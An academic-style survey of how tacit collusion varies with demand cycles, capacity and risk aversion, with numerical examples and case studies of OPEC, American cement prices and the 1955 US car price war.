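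The discount factor, δ, can also vary. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, holds demand constant and draws a new δ at random each period. Firms can sustain higher prices in periods when δ is high, and larger swings in δ reduce collusive prices and profits. If interest rates rise near the top of a boom, they should therefore weaken collusion further.

A rival theory also relates prices to current and expected future profits, but it makes the opposite prediction. In a customer market, buyers are slow to change supplier, so a firm that cuts its price now will sell more for years. As Rotemberg and Woodford explain, such a firm lowers its price when it expects future profits to be high relative to current ones, because new customers are then worth more. Colluding firms can charge more in the same circumstances, because each has more to lose by cheating.

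Rotemberg and Woodford tried to distinguish the two theories by looking at military spending, which changes demand for reasons that have little to do with firms' costs. In the United States, increases in military spending had raised output, interest rates and real wages. Higher interest rates reduce the value of future profits, so colluding firms should cut their margins and hire more workers, while firms in customer markets should raise their margins and hire fewer. The increase in wages fits the theory of collusion better. The evidence is indirect, however, because it concerns the whole economy and does not identify any colluding firms. A more direct test is whether an industry's prices are higher when its demand is about to grow than when it is about to shrink. If they are, and costs do not explain the difference, that favours collusion over customer markets.

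## How limited capacity and fixed costs change the answer

In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, each firm can supply the whole market at a constant cost per unit and values an extra dollar equally in slumps and booms. Real industries often differ on both counts. A cement plant has limited capacity, and a government that depends on oil revenue needs an extra dollar most when that revenue is low. Either difference can change the point in the cycle at which collusion is weakest.

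### Spare capacity and the temptation to cheat

A firm with little spare capacity gains little by undercutting, because it cannot serve the customers it attracts. But if its rivals cannot supply the whole market, they cannot retaliate by driving its profit down to zero. Limited capacity therefore reduces both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it, and the size of each reduction depends on demand.

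Staiger and Wolak (1992) added capacity constraints to Rotemberg and Saloner's model in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*. In each period, firms choose capacity before they know demand, then observe demand and set prices. Demand is still independent from one period to the next, so only the temptation to undercut varies with current demand.

Suppose two firms have no production costs, each can make 4 units, and demand is θ − p, where p is the price. If both charge the monopoly price, the temptation to undercut it is:

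| θ | Monopoly output | Temptation, capacity 4 each | Temptation, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When θ is 16, both firms are already producing all they can, so a firm that cheats has nothing more to sell. As demand falls to 8, the firms have more idle capacity and more to gain from cheating. Staiger and Wolak therefore found support for the older view that low demand breaks collusion, and they gave excess capacity as the reason. Below 8, however, a cheating firm could already serve every customer, so a further fall in demand only reduces its gain from cheating. This may be why Bernhardt and Rastad read the same model as predicting price wars at intermediate levels of demand.

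In Staiger and Wolak's model, firms with a little excess capacity fight "mild" price wars, lowering their prices together and keeping their market shares. When excess capacity is large, they may fight "severe" price wars, in which they undercut each other and their market shares fluctuate.

Firms cannot always avoid a severe price war by agreeing on a lower price, because limited capacity creates a second way to cheat, which Knittel and Lepore call over-cutting. Suppose each firm can make 4.5 units, θ is 12 and the agreed price is 3, so each earns 13.5. Either firm could instead earn 14.1 by letting the other sell out and charging the remaining customers 3.75. Sometimes no single price can deter both undercutting and over-cutting. The firms then do best to stop colluding for that period, and each sets a price that the other cannot predict.

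*Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints*, a paper from the London School of Economics, also predicts that collusion is harder to sustain in slumps, but for a different reason. It considers whether firms want to belong to a cartel at all, and concludes that large cartels cannot last when demand is low and excess capacity is high.

### Spare capacity and the punishment

Demand in Staiger and Wolak's model is independent over time, so capacity cannot make the punishment larger at one point in the business cycle than at another. Fabra makes this effect possible by using Haltiwanger and Harrington's demand cycle and giving every firm the same fixed capacity.

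The other firms can punish a cheat most severely by selling everything they can make at a price of zero. The cheat then charges the most profitable price to the customers they cannot serve. Fabra notes that the results are the same if the firms permanently return to ordinary competition instead.

Demand is again θ − p, with θ equal to 12 in a boom and 8 in a slump. Under full collusion, each of two firms earns 18 in the boom and 8 in the slump. Suppose each firm can make at most 10 units and punishes cheating by giving its output away. In the boom, the rival gives away 10 units, which leaves the cheat a demand of 2 − p. The cheat charges 1 and earns 1, so a period of punishment costs it 17. In the slump, the rival can serve the whole market, so punishment costs the cheat all 8.

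If each firm can make only 4.5 units, the rival leaves the cheat a demand of 7.5 − p in the boom. The cheat charges 3.75 and earns 14.1, which is 3.9 less than under collusion. In the slump it earns 3.1, which is 4.9 less. Collusive profit is more than twice as high in the boom, but the threat of a price war is weaker there because a firm still earns a good profit during the war.

Now suppose that θ runs 8, 10, 12, 10 and then repeats. The table shows the lowest δ for full collusion in each period:

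| Period | Temptation, capacity 10 | One-period loss, capacity 10 | Lowest δ, capacity 10 | Temptation, capacity 4.5 | One-period loss, capacity 4.5 | Lowest δ, capacity 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 8 | 8 | 0.37 | 8 | 4.9 | 0.63 |
| Demand rising | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.46 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.69 |
| Peak | 18 | 17 | 0.61 | 9 | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| Demand falling | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.53 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.68 |

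With a capacity of 10, collusion is weakest at the peak, and weaker when demand is falling than when it is rising, as in Haltiwanger and Harrington. With a capacity of 4.5, it is weakest just before the peak, because a firm that cheats at that point faces its first period of punishment at the peak, when punishment hurts least. But the difference between rising and falling demand is small in this case, at 0.69 against 0.68.

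Fabra proves that every demand cycle with a single peak has one threshold capacity. Collusion is weakest while demand is still growing if firms have less capacity than this, and at the peak or later if they have more. In this example, the threshold is 5 units per firm. Collusion can be weakest during the upswing even when firms have spare capacity. For example, with 4.5 units each, the two firms can make 9 units in total but sell only 6 at the peak.

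In Fabra's numerical examples, where monopoly output at the peak is 100, the switch comes at a capacity per firm of about 45 if demand shifts by the same number of units at every price. If demand shifts by the same proportion at every price, the switch ranges from 57 for a symmetric cycle to 81 for one in which demand falls slowly after the peak. An observer would therefore need to know a lot about an industry to say which side of the switch it is on. Fabra also assumes that all firms have equal capacity, so the result may not apply to a cartel in which one member has most of the idle capacity.

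### When firms choose how much to build

Firms choose how much capacity to build, and a colluding firm may want spare capacity as a threat to its rivals. Staiger and Wolak model this choice, but Paha points out in *Cartel Formation with Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty* that capacity in their model lasts only one period. Knittel and Lepore instead let two firms choose capacity once, before a demand cycle begins.

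The outcome depends on the cost of capacity. If capacity is cheap, the firms build far more than they need, so that they can punish a cheat even at the peak. At the same level of demand, prices are then generally higher when demand is rising than when it is falling, as Haltiwanger and Harrington found. If capacity is expensive, the firms build little, which limits what a cheat could sell at the peak but also weakens the punishment there. Prices are then generally lower when demand is rising. At intermediate costs, no general rule holds. In one of Knittel and Lepore's numerical examples, prices follow the expensive-capacity pattern when firms are more patient and the cheap-capacity pattern when they are less patient. At a δ of 0.68, the pattern depends on the level of demand: prices are lower in the upswing than in the downswing when demand is high, and higher in the upswing when demand is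 low.

Expensive capacity can also cause a price war at the bottom of the cycle. In the high-cost example, firms with a δ of 0.8 stop colluding in the period of lowest demand and set prices unpredictably between 0.056 and 0.075. When δ is 0.78 or 0.76, there is no price war, because less patient firms build more capacity. Apart from such wars, prices in the example rise and fall with demand at every δ, so the falling boom prices that Rotemberg and Saloner described do not appear.

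Given these results, an economist who tests for collusion by checking whether prices are higher when demand is about to grow would overlook colluding firms in an industry with expensive capacity. Knittel and Lepore suggest looking instead at periods when the cost of capacity changes, to see whether the pattern reverses. They also show that their results hold if firms can adjust capacity later, as long as adjusting takes time and has a high enough fixed cost. Firms may have idle plant because they misjudged demand, rather than because they planned it as a threat. Paha mentions a peroxide case in which firms had built capacity for growth that never came.

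### Why need requires both risk aversion and fixed costs

Fixed costs cancel out of the decision to cheat if a firm values every dollar equally. Bernhardt and Rastad drop that assumption. In their model, the cartel members are states that care about what oil or mineral profits do for their citizens, who value an extra dollar more when they are poor.

Two such states choose their output in the market of the earlier examples, where the price is θ minus the total, and demand is independent over time. Each state pays a fixed cost c every period and values a remaining profit of π at π^α, where α is at most 1. The lower α is, the faster the value of an extra dollar declines as profit grows, and the more risk averse the state is. If both states keep to half of monopoly output, each has θ²/8 − c left. A state that cheats has 9θ²/64 − c. The temptation is therefore

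(9θ²/64 − c)^α − (θ²/8 − c)^α.

The table gives its value with α = 1/3 and c = 1/9, and then with each ingredient removed. The columns use different units, so only the changes within a column are meaningful.

| θ | Risk aversion and fixed cost | Risk aversion only (c = 0) | Fixed cost only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.250 |

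Without a fixed cost, states are more tempted to cheat in booms than in slumps, even though they are risk-averse. Cheating always raises a state's profit by an eighth. When θ rises from 1 to 4, that gain becomes 16 times as large, while each dollar of it is worth about a sixth as much to the state, so the temptation to cheat becomes two and a half times as large.

The fixed cost changes this because it takes up most of the profit in a slump. When θ is 1, a state that complies has 0.014 left after paying the fixed cost, while a state that cheats has 0.030, more than twice as much. When θ is 4, cheating raises what is left from 1.89 to 2.14, an increase of only 13%. The temptation to cheat is therefore U-shaped in θ. It is lowest when θ is about 1.6 and rises faster below that point than above it. If the punishment were worth 0.05, the states could sustain monopoly output for any θ between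 about 1.1 and 3.7. Outside that range, they would have to produce more to make cheating less attractive.

The U-shape appears only if risk aversion is moderate. If the states are not risk averse enough, the temptation always rises with demand, and if they are too risk averse, it always falls as demand rises. Greater need does not always weaken collusion, because a state with high fixed costs also has more to fear from a return to competition, which might leave it with almost nothing. Bernhardt and Rastad find that where higher fixed costs or more risk aversion do not shift collusion in the same direction at every level of demand, they make it harder in slumps but easier in booms. Turner (2025) shows that when managers are averse to losses, a fall in demand can make collusion easier and cause new cartels to form.

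Bernhardt and Rastad assume that states neither save nor borrow. A government with large reserves could spend them in a slump instead of cheating, so the model suits members that rely on each year's revenue to cover that year's spending. The argument may also apply to some companies. Bernhardt and Rastad mention family-owned and heavily indebted firms, and cite Busse's 2002 finding that financially troubled airlines started price wars.

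### OPEC in 1986 and 1997

Bernhardt and Rastad's main example is OPEC. They write that its two largest production wars took place in 1986 and 1997, when demand was extremely low. That description is reasonable for 1986 but doubtful for 1997.

OPEC doubled the real price of oil in 1979–80. Demand for its oil fell by nearly 40% between 1979 and 1982 and stayed low, according to Gately's *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (1986). Saudi Arabia made the deepest cuts, from about 10 million barrels a day at the start of the decade to an average of 3.4 million in 1985, according to Jordan's *Boom to bust*, but it gave up on these cuts late that year. By mid-1986 OPEC was producing about 4 million barrels a day more than in August 1985, and Saudi Arabia accounted for over half of the increase. The price had fallen by more than half, to about $12 a barrel.

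Saudi Arabia is a poor example of a member cheating out of desperation, even though demand for OPEC's oil was low and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had suffered the sharpest falls in revenue. By Bernhardt and Rastad's measure it is one of the less needy members, with $1,789 a head in export revenue from sources other than oil in recent data, against Venezuela's $127. Fortune's *As oil prices tank, where did OPEC go wrong* (2015) describes it as tired of holding up the price without the other members' support, which sounds more like a motive for punishment than for cheating. The price war also cost Saudi Arabia little, because its extra sales almost made up for the lower price, while OPEC's total revenue fell sharply.

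The 1997 war began when demand looked strong. That November, OPEC raised its combined quotas from 25.0 to 27.5 million barrels a day (Knott, *OPEC's weak ray of hope*, 1998). Former Saudi oil minister Ahmed Zaki Yamani said surging Asian demand had inspired the increase (Oil & Gas Journal, *Asia not to blame for OPEC's woes*, 1998). The Independent reported that OPEC was adjusting the quotas because members were already exceeding them. Both accounts fit Rotemberg and Saloner's theory at least as well as they fit Bernhardt and Rastad's. Asia's financial crisis, which had begun that summer, then cut demand, and American crude lost nearly half its value in the first eleven months of 1998.

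Need may better explain why the members took so long to stop. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC meeting plan fails to rally oil price* reported that in March 1998 Venezuela was still refusing to cut its output, and Saudi Arabia would not cut while others exceeded their quotas. Many members had also expanded capacity with foreign investment since 1986. The oil economist Fadhil Chalabi, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Saudi Arabia again key to global crude oil market outlook*, thought the members could not fully control this capacity because they had to recover its cost.

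Two wars are too few to test a theory, so studies of many months of quota violations are more useful. In *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress*, Dibooglu and AlGudhea measured how far each OPEC member exceeded its quota between 1986 and 2004. After a price change of ordinary size, most members ended up overproducing whether the price had risen or fallen. If need drove cheating, they would have overproduced after falls and held back after rises. They did this mainly in simulations of price shocks 100 times the usual size, which hardly ever happen. OPEC as a whole did follow this pattern after ordinary shocks, but the members' restraint after a price rise was short-lived.

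Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad (2017), in *On quota violations of OPEC members*, studied quarterly data from 1995 to 2007. Their evidence is consistent with the view that capacity limits restrain members in good times, while the quota system restrains them in bad times. The point about good times agrees with Staiger and Wolak, because a state already pumping at full capacity cannot cheat by pumping more.

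Bernhardt and Rastad also expect a well-run cartel to give its needier members a larger share of output in slumps. Between 1965 and 2009, Venezuela's share did tend to rise after the oil price fell, and Saudi Arabia's tended to shrink. But wealthy Kuwait's share also rose, and much poorer Nigeria's shrank. Bernhardt and Rastad call any explanation of these patterns speculative.

### The models side by side

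| Model | Main assumptions | When collusion is weakest | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Porter | Firms see neither demand nor their rivals' output | When demand is unexpectedly low | They cannot tell weak demand from cheating |
| Rotemberg and Saloner | Firms see demand, which is independent over time; ample capacity | When demand is high | The temptation rises and the punishment does not |
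| Kandori | As above, but demand is correlated over time | When demand is high, under certain conditions | Current demand affects the temptation more than the punishment |
| Haltiwanger and Harrington | Firms foresee a demand cycle; ample capacity | At the peak or while demand is falling | The worst part of the cycle comes next, so there is less to lose |
| Bagwell and Staiger, *Collusion over the Business Cycle* | Demand switches at random between fast and slow growth | In slow growth if growth tends to persist; in fast growth if it tends to reverse | Firms that expect growth have more to lose |
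| Staiger and Wolak | Demand is independent over time; firms choose capacity every period | When low demand leaves capacity idle | A cheat has more to sell |
| Fabra | Firms foresee a cycle; capacity is fixed | Before the peak if capacity is small; at the peak or later if it is large | Firms with little capacity cannot punish much when demand is high |
| Knittel and Lepore | Firms foresee a cycle and choose capacity once | At equal demand, generally in the upswing if capacity is expensive and in the downswing if it is cheap | The cost of capacity determines how much firms can threaten to sell |
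| Bernhardt and Rastad | Demand is independent over time; members are risk averse and have fixed costs | When demand is very low or very high | Extra profit is worth most in a slump, but there is more of it to gain in a boom |

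## American cement, 1947 to 1989

Portland cement, the binder in concrete, is nearly the same whoever makes it, so buyers choose largely on price. It is also heavy for its value and costly to transport, so most customers buy from a handful of plants in their own region. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen (1986), in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, report that the four largest American producers had 26% of the national market in 1972, or 73% after adjusting for regional markets. Cement was also unusually profitable. Of the 57 concentrated industries they studied, it was one of five whose price–cost margin averaged more than 40% between 1958 and 1981.

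Demand for cement rises and falls with construction. Scherer had singled out cement as an industry where collusion repeatedly broke down in recessions, so if his view held anywhere, it should have held there. Rotemberg and Saloner found, to their surprise, that cement's relative price was strongly countercyclical.

### Cement prices and economic growth

Rotemberg and Saloner took the average price of portland cement in each year from 1947 to 1981 and divided it by a price index. They did this with two indexes, one for all producer prices and one for construction materials. They then regressed the growth of each relative price on the growth of gross national product (GNP), the total output of the economy. They repeated each regression with a correction for serial correlation, the tendency of a regression's errors to carry over from one year to the next.

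| Cement price relative to | Corrected for serial correlation | Coefficient on GNP growth | Standard error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All producer prices | No | −0.438 | 0.236 | 10% |
| All producer prices | Yes | −0.456 | 0.197 | 15% |
| Construction materials | No | −0.875 | 0.161 | 48% |
| Construction materials | Yes | −0.816 | 0.149 | 52% |

In the first row, cement's relative price grows 0.44 percentage points more slowly when GNP grows one point faster. Although this comparison uses growth rates, it tests whether the price is low when demand is high, not whether it is lower when demand is rising than when it is falling. A price that falls as demand rises and recovers as demand falls will be lowest when demand peaks.

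A coefficient is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. The first of the four coefficients is just short of that, at 1.9 times its standard error, and the others are 2.3, 5.4 and 5.5 times theirs. Rotemberg and Saloner write that the coefficients are "all significantly different from zero at the five percent level", which is wrong if they mean all four. But they had just explained that the test requires the correction for serial correlation, so they probably meant the two corrected coefficients, which are both significant.

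The choice of index makes more difference than the correction. The two uncorrected regressions cover the same years and use the same GNP figures, so the gap of 0.44 between their coefficients measures how much the prices of construction materials in general rose relative to those of other goods for each extra point of GNP growth. About half of the larger coefficient therefore comes from other building materials becoming more expensive in booms rather than from anything cement producers did.

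The regressions also imply that if GNP did not grow, cement's relative price would rise by 2.5% a year, or by 3.8% measured against the index for construction materials. GNP would have to grow by more than 5.7%, or 4.3% using the construction index, for the relative price to fall. In a year of ordinary growth, then, cement still became more expensive relative to other producer goods, but more slowly than in a recession.

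As a more casual check, Rotemberg and Saloner point out that cement's real price rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in the boom years 1955 and 1959. This pattern also depends on the price index used to adjust for inflation. The average mill price rose from $16.30 a tonne in 1954 to $17.00 in 1955, faster than consumer prices, so cement can have become cheaper only relative to goods whose prices rose even faster. In 1958 and 1959 the mill price roughly kept pace with consumer prices.

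Domowitz and colleagues show a much larger drop in 1959, of 9.1% relative to manufacturing as a whole. But the mill price rose slightly that year, and seven of the 39 high-margin industries in their table had their largest relative price fall in 1959, so the figure probably reflects a quirk in the data rather than a price war in cement. Their figures for slumps are more useful. American factories ran at less than 80% of capacity in 1961, 1970, 1975 and 1980. Cement's relative price rose by 0.4% in 1961, 5.5% in 1970 and 7.2% in 1975. It fell by 5.9% in 1980, the only one of the four years that fits what Scherer would have expected.

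The industry's margins seem to fit Scherer's view better. By Domowitz and colleagues' measure, cement's margin was highest in 1959, at 49%, when demand was strong, and lowest in 1981, at 34%, when demand was weak. But they subtract the whole payroll from sales, which exaggerates such swings if part of the payroll is fixed. Comparing two years so far apart also captures any other changes in the industry's costs.

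Rotemberg and Saloner did not consider their result conclusive. Cement demand might follow GNP only loosely, although cement output growth had a correlation of 0.69 with GNP growth and 0.77 with construction growth. They had no structural model to estimate separately how much buyers want at each price and what price sellers charge at each level of output. They also left out capacity, which Scherer would probably have expected to push the price down.

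### Comparing rising and falling demand

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Nebraska, *Oligopolistic pricing over the deterministic market demand cycle*, Sukharomana (1998) estimated such a model to test Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory. Rosenbaum and Sukharomana (2001) later published an article under the same title.

The theory assumes that firms know the future path of demand. Sukharomana considered this realistic for cement, because builders plan their projects in advance and take time to complete them. Sukharomana therefore divided the demand cycles between 1974 and 1989 into booms and busts and used the actual direction of demand as a proxy for what firms expected. This is a strong assumption at turning points, since few producers can have foreseen how deep the slump of the early 1980s would be. It is easier to accept once a slump is under way, because firms then need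 only expect it to continue.

The data cover 25 regional markets. Price and output affect each other, so a regression of one on the other would mix up the behaviour of buyers and sellers. Sukharomana used three-stage least squares, which isolates the part of each variable that outside influences explain and then estimates the demand and supply equations together. The estimated prices supported the view that firms colluded tacitly. García and colleagues likewise summarise the published result, for 1972 to 1989, as showing that the price at a given output was lower in the bust than in the boom, other things equal.

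The qualification that other things be equal matters because comparing two years can give either answer. Americans used 76.8 million tonnes of cement in 1972, when demand was rising, and 74.8 million in 1974, when it was falling. After inflation, the price was 10% higher in 1974, contrary to the theory, but the first oil shock had come in between. Americans used 67.5 million tonnes in 1976, when demand was rising, and 66.1 million in 1981, when it was falling. The price was 4% lower in 1981, as the theory predicts.

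Sukharomana also tested a second prediction, that collusive profits peak before demand does. In the four-period cycle used earlier to explain Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, with a δ of 0.52, each firm earns 50 at the trough, 68 when demand is rising, 65 at the peak and 63 when demand is falling. Firms earn less at the peak than one period earlier because they have to cut the price so far. In the cement data, profit peaked ahead of demand in only some markets, and Sukharomana concluded that the case for tacit collusion needed further study. The mixed result does not rule out collusion, because firms patient enough to charge the monopoly price throughout the cycle would earn most at the peak.

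Rotemberg and Saloner's result concerns the level of demand, while Rosenbaum and Sukharomana's concerns whether demand is rising or falling at a given output, so both can be right. Haltiwanger and Harrington's model can produce both results. In the same four-period cycle with a δ of 0.55, the price is lowest at the peak, so regressing price growth on demand growth would give a negative coefficient. But at equal demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

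The two results are compatible, but this does not show that collusion caused either of them. One comes from a national average and the other from regional markets, and the periods they cover overlap by only about a decade.

### Slow price changes, fuel, imports and idle plant

Cement could become relatively cheap in a boom merely because its price is slow to change. Carlton (1986), in *The Rigidity of Prices*, tracked what individual buyers paid for industrial goods between 1957 and 1966. Cement prices stayed the same for 13.2 months on average, the longest of the 11 product groups. If other prices rise by 3% in a boom and the cement price rises a year later, cement is relatively cheap until its price catches up, possibly in the next recession. Late price changes are common in other industries too. Baker and Woodward, in *Market Power and the Cross-Industry Behavior of Prices Around a Business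 Cycle*, found that changes in total industrial output tended to come before changes in price in 14 of 17 broad industries.

Domowitz and colleagues found that in the high-margin industries they studied, including cement, prices grew 1.3 percentage points more slowly when factories' use of capacity rose by ten points. This agrees with Rotemberg and Saloner. But prices in these industries also adjusted more gradually than in others, and Domowitz and colleagues thought this might well matter more than the direct response to the business cycle.

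But slow adjustment cannot explain why the dollar price of cement fell between 1960 and 1966, when demand was growing. American consumption rose by 23% over those years, while the mill price fell from $19.80 to $18.50. Greater efficiency is an unlikely cause, since Dunne, Klimek and Schmitz (2009), in *Does Foreign Competition Spur Productivity?*, found that the industry's productivity was falling in the 1960s and 1970s. Imports supplied less than 2% of the market. These years are probably the best evidence in the cement record that collusion weakened as demand grew. But the price fell gradually over six years, and Rotemberg and Saloner's model is about temporary peaks in demand. In a long expansion, firms that expect further growth should find it easier to collude.

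Fuel costs are a more serious problem for the 1970s. Cement kilns burn a great deal of fuel, and *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2014) found in nearly 40 years of data that cement producers passed on industry-wide cost changes in full. The oil shock of 1973 raised their costs just as the economy was entering a recession. By 1975 consumption had fallen by 22% and the mill price had risen by 41%. Rotemberg and Saloner's regressions contain no measure of cost, so any price rise that fuel caused in those years appears as an effect of weak demand. The 5.5% relative rise in 1970 is better evidence for their theory because it came before the oil shocks, but it could also have happened because cement prices were slow to catch up with the inflation of the late 1960s.

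Imports cannot explain the regressions, since they never reached 6% of American consumption between 1947 and 1981. They matter more for the later study. Imports rose from 2.2 million tonnes in 1982 to 14.1 million in 1988, and Dunne and colleagues put them at some 20–30% of American production from the mid-1980s on. Much of the increase came while demand was rising, since national consumption grew every year from 1983 to 1987. Over those five years the mill price fell by 18% after inflation. Foreign competition should thus have made prices look lower in the boom, the opposite of what Rosenbaum and Sukharomana found. It could have contributed to their result only in regions where imports were arriving while construction was shrinking.

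Spare capacity is harder to rule out. Rotemberg and Saloner defended leaving it out by arguing that firms build in response to demand, and that it would be surprising if they built so much in a boom that capacity grew faster than demand. This is persuasive for a single boom year, but less so for an expansion as long as that of the 1960s, when producers had time to build too much.

Capacity could also explain why prices were lower when demand was falling. Suppose a region's plants can make 100 units and sell 90 during the upswing. The firms order new plants, which raise capacity to 120 by the time sales have peaked and fallen back to 90. The region now has 30 idle units instead of 10. In Staiger and Wolak's model, the extra idle capacity would make undercutting more tempting and lower the price, whatever the firms expected of future demand. The new plants might also lower marginal cost, because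 the firms could make the 90 units in their newest kilns. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the supply equation's adjustments for cost and capacity.

Tight capacity would have the opposite effect. In Fabra's model, firms with little capacity find it hardest to collude before the peak, so prices should be lower when demand is rising. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints* lists cement among the industries where capacity is tight, citing Rosenbaum and Sukharomana as well as Iwand and Rosenbaum's *Pricing strategies in supergames with capacity constraints* (1991). But Rosenbaum and Sukharomana found prices lower when demand was falling, which suggests that capacity was not tight enough to have this effect in most of their markets. American cement output fell by a quarter between 1979 and 1982, so many plants must have been idle or closed for part of the period. Evidence that prices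 fell as much in regions that had built no new plants before the slump as in regions that had would favour Haltiwanger and Harrington's explanation over one based on idle capacity.

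## The American car price war of 1955

In the cement record, changes in conduct are hard to separate from changes in fuel costs, imports and capacity. The American car market of the mid-1950s offers a different kind of evidence, because each big carmaker sold many models, and the pattern of prices across models within a single year can show whether the carmakers were competing. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (Bresnahan, 1987) concluded from this pattern that they colluded tacitly in 1954 and 1956 but competed in 1955. Rotemberg and Saloner cite the episode as a case of collusion failing in a boom.

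### High sales and low prices

Bresnahan's figures are for model years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year. Income and spending are in 1957 dollars, and profits are for the five largest carmakers.

| Model year | Cars made (millions) | Car prices relative to consumer prices | Change in quality-adjusted price | Spending on other durable goods ($bn) | Disposable income per head ($) | Profits ($bn) |
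|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 6.13 | 1.01 | – | 14.5 | 1,623 | 2.58 |
| 1954 | 5.51 | 0.99 | – | 14.5 | 1,609 | 2.25 |
| 1955 | 7.94 | 0.95 | −2.5% | 16.1 | 1,659 | 3.91 |
| 1956 | 5.80 | 0.97 | +6.3% | 17.1 | 1,717 | 2.21 |
| 1957 | 6.12 | 0.98 | +6.1% | 17.0 | 1,732 | 2.38 |

Car output rose by 44% in 1955 and fell by 27% in 1956. Spending on other durable goods rose by only 11% in 1955 and kept rising in 1956. Higher demand would not explain why cars became cheaper, either. Buyers also turned to smaller, less expensive cars in 1955 only. Economists found this so puzzling that Paul Samuelson reportedly told students he would fail any econometrics paper that claimed to explain car sales in 1955.

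The makers' profits rose by 74%. Bresnahan argues that this does not show they were competing less, because carmakers have large fixed costs and so look profitable in any year of high sales, whatever their margin on each car.

### How prices can reveal conduct

Bresnahan's model places every car on a single scale of quality. Each buyer takes one new car or none, and buyers differ in how much they will pay for an extra point of quality. If two cars have prices P₁ and P₂ and qualities x₁ and x₂, the buyer who is indifferent between them values a point of quality at

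(P₂ − P₁)/(x₂ − x₁).

Buyers who value quality more than this prefer the better car, and the rest prefer the other. A car therefore competes directly only with its two neighbours on the scale, and the closer a neighbour is, the more customers a small price cut wins from it.

For example, suppose that buyers value a point of quality at anything from nothing to $400, in equal numbers at each value. Car A is 10 points better than a used car and costs $1,000 more to make than the used car sells for. Car B, from another maker, is slightly better than A. The profit-maximising margin on A, in dollars above its marginal cost, is:

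| | Makers collude | Makers compete |
|---|---|---|
| B is 1 point better and costs $200 more to make | $1,500 | $118 |
| B is 5 points better and costs $1,000 more to make | $1,500 | $400 |

The margin on A depends heavily on how close B is when the two makers compete, but not when they collude, because colluding makers don't want to take customers from each other. A single firm that made both cars would also charge $1,500 above cost for A, so under collusion it makes no difference who owns B.

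In the mid-1950s General Motors made most of the large cars, while all the major makers sold small ones. A return to competition should therefore have cut the prices of small cars most, which would explain why buyers turned to them in 1955. Ellison (2022), in *Static Competition*, another set of MIT lecture slides, points out that Bresnahan could simply have checked whether prices fell most for cars with close rivals. But every price in the model depends on all the others, and Bresnahan wanted to test whether the theory could explain the size of the price changes as well as their direction.

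Bresnahan therefore estimated the whole model, using list prices, production figures and specifications for 80 to 85 cars a year. A car's quality depends on its weight, length, horsepower, number of cylinders and whether it is a hardtop, and its marginal cost rises with quality. In one version the makers maximise their joint profit, and in the other each maximises its own, taking its rivals' prices as given. He estimated both versions separately for each year, so the test does not use the fact that output was high and prices were low in 1955, and that fact is independent evidence for his conclusion.

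### What the tests found

Bresnahan added two less realistic models as a check. One treats every car as made by a separate firm. The other, called hedonic, predicts a car's price from its specifications and its maker, without any theory of how firms behave. He then used Cox tests to compare the four models. Each test treats one model as true and checks whether another can explain its errors. A statistic above about 2 or below about -2 rejects the model treated as true.

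In 1954 and 1956, collusion was the only model that was not rejected against any alternative. In 1955, competition was the only such model, and collusion was rejected against all three alternatives. For 1956, the test statistics for collusion are 1.2 against competition, 0.8 against the separate-firms model and 1.6 against the hedonic model. Those for competition are −2.4 against collusion and −4.6 against the separate-firms model. The most important rejection for 1956, that of competition in favour of collusion, is therefore fairly narrow.

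The share of the variation in list prices that each model explains points the same way:

| | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Competition | 91% | 96% | 93% |

The quantities add little evidence. Collusion and competition explain them almost equally well in 1954 and 1956, and the hedonic model explains them better than either in all three years. Bresnahan concluded that the prices gave the tests most of their power.

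The estimates of buyers' tastes and production costs also support the view that conduct changed in 1955, because they are similar in all three years under that assumption. If the makers instead colluded throughout, the cost parameter has to be about ten times as high in 1955 as in 1954 or 1956, and buyers have to dislike longer cars in 1955 only.

Bresnahan also checked whether the results depended on his assumptions. The model slightly overpredicted General Motors' prices, so he allowed its cars to have higher quality or different costs, and no test result changed. The results also held when he accounted for the stock of similar used cars. A more serious worry was that a small error in measuring quality could put two cars in the wrong order and so give them the wrong neighbours. When he allowed for such errors, he could no longer run the Cox test, but competition still fitted best in 1955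 and collusion in the other years.

Finally, he calculated that if the makers had also colluded in 1955, they would have sold 7.1 million cars, at prices about half a percent above the average for 1954 and 1956. The price war therefore accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2.3 million cars by which output in 1955 exceeded the average for those two years, or a little over a third. In the lecture that accompanied the slides, Ellison (2022) put the share at a little over a quarter, apparently by dividing an 11% fall by a 40% rise, although the two percentages have different bases. On either figure, most of the surge came from higher demand. The 0.8 million is close to the 0.6 million sales in 1955 that a standard model of car demand, by Gregory Chow, had left unexplained.

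### Doubts about the method

Bresnahan's results depend on a simple model of the car market. Ellison objects that a single scale of quality can make two very different vehicles look like near-perfect substitutes. He doubts that even the Mercury Montclair and the Chevrolet Bel Air, two similar-looking cars of 1955, were close enough substitutes for competition to drive their prices down to cost. Bresnahan also chose the formulas linking specifications to quality and quality to cost largely for convenience.

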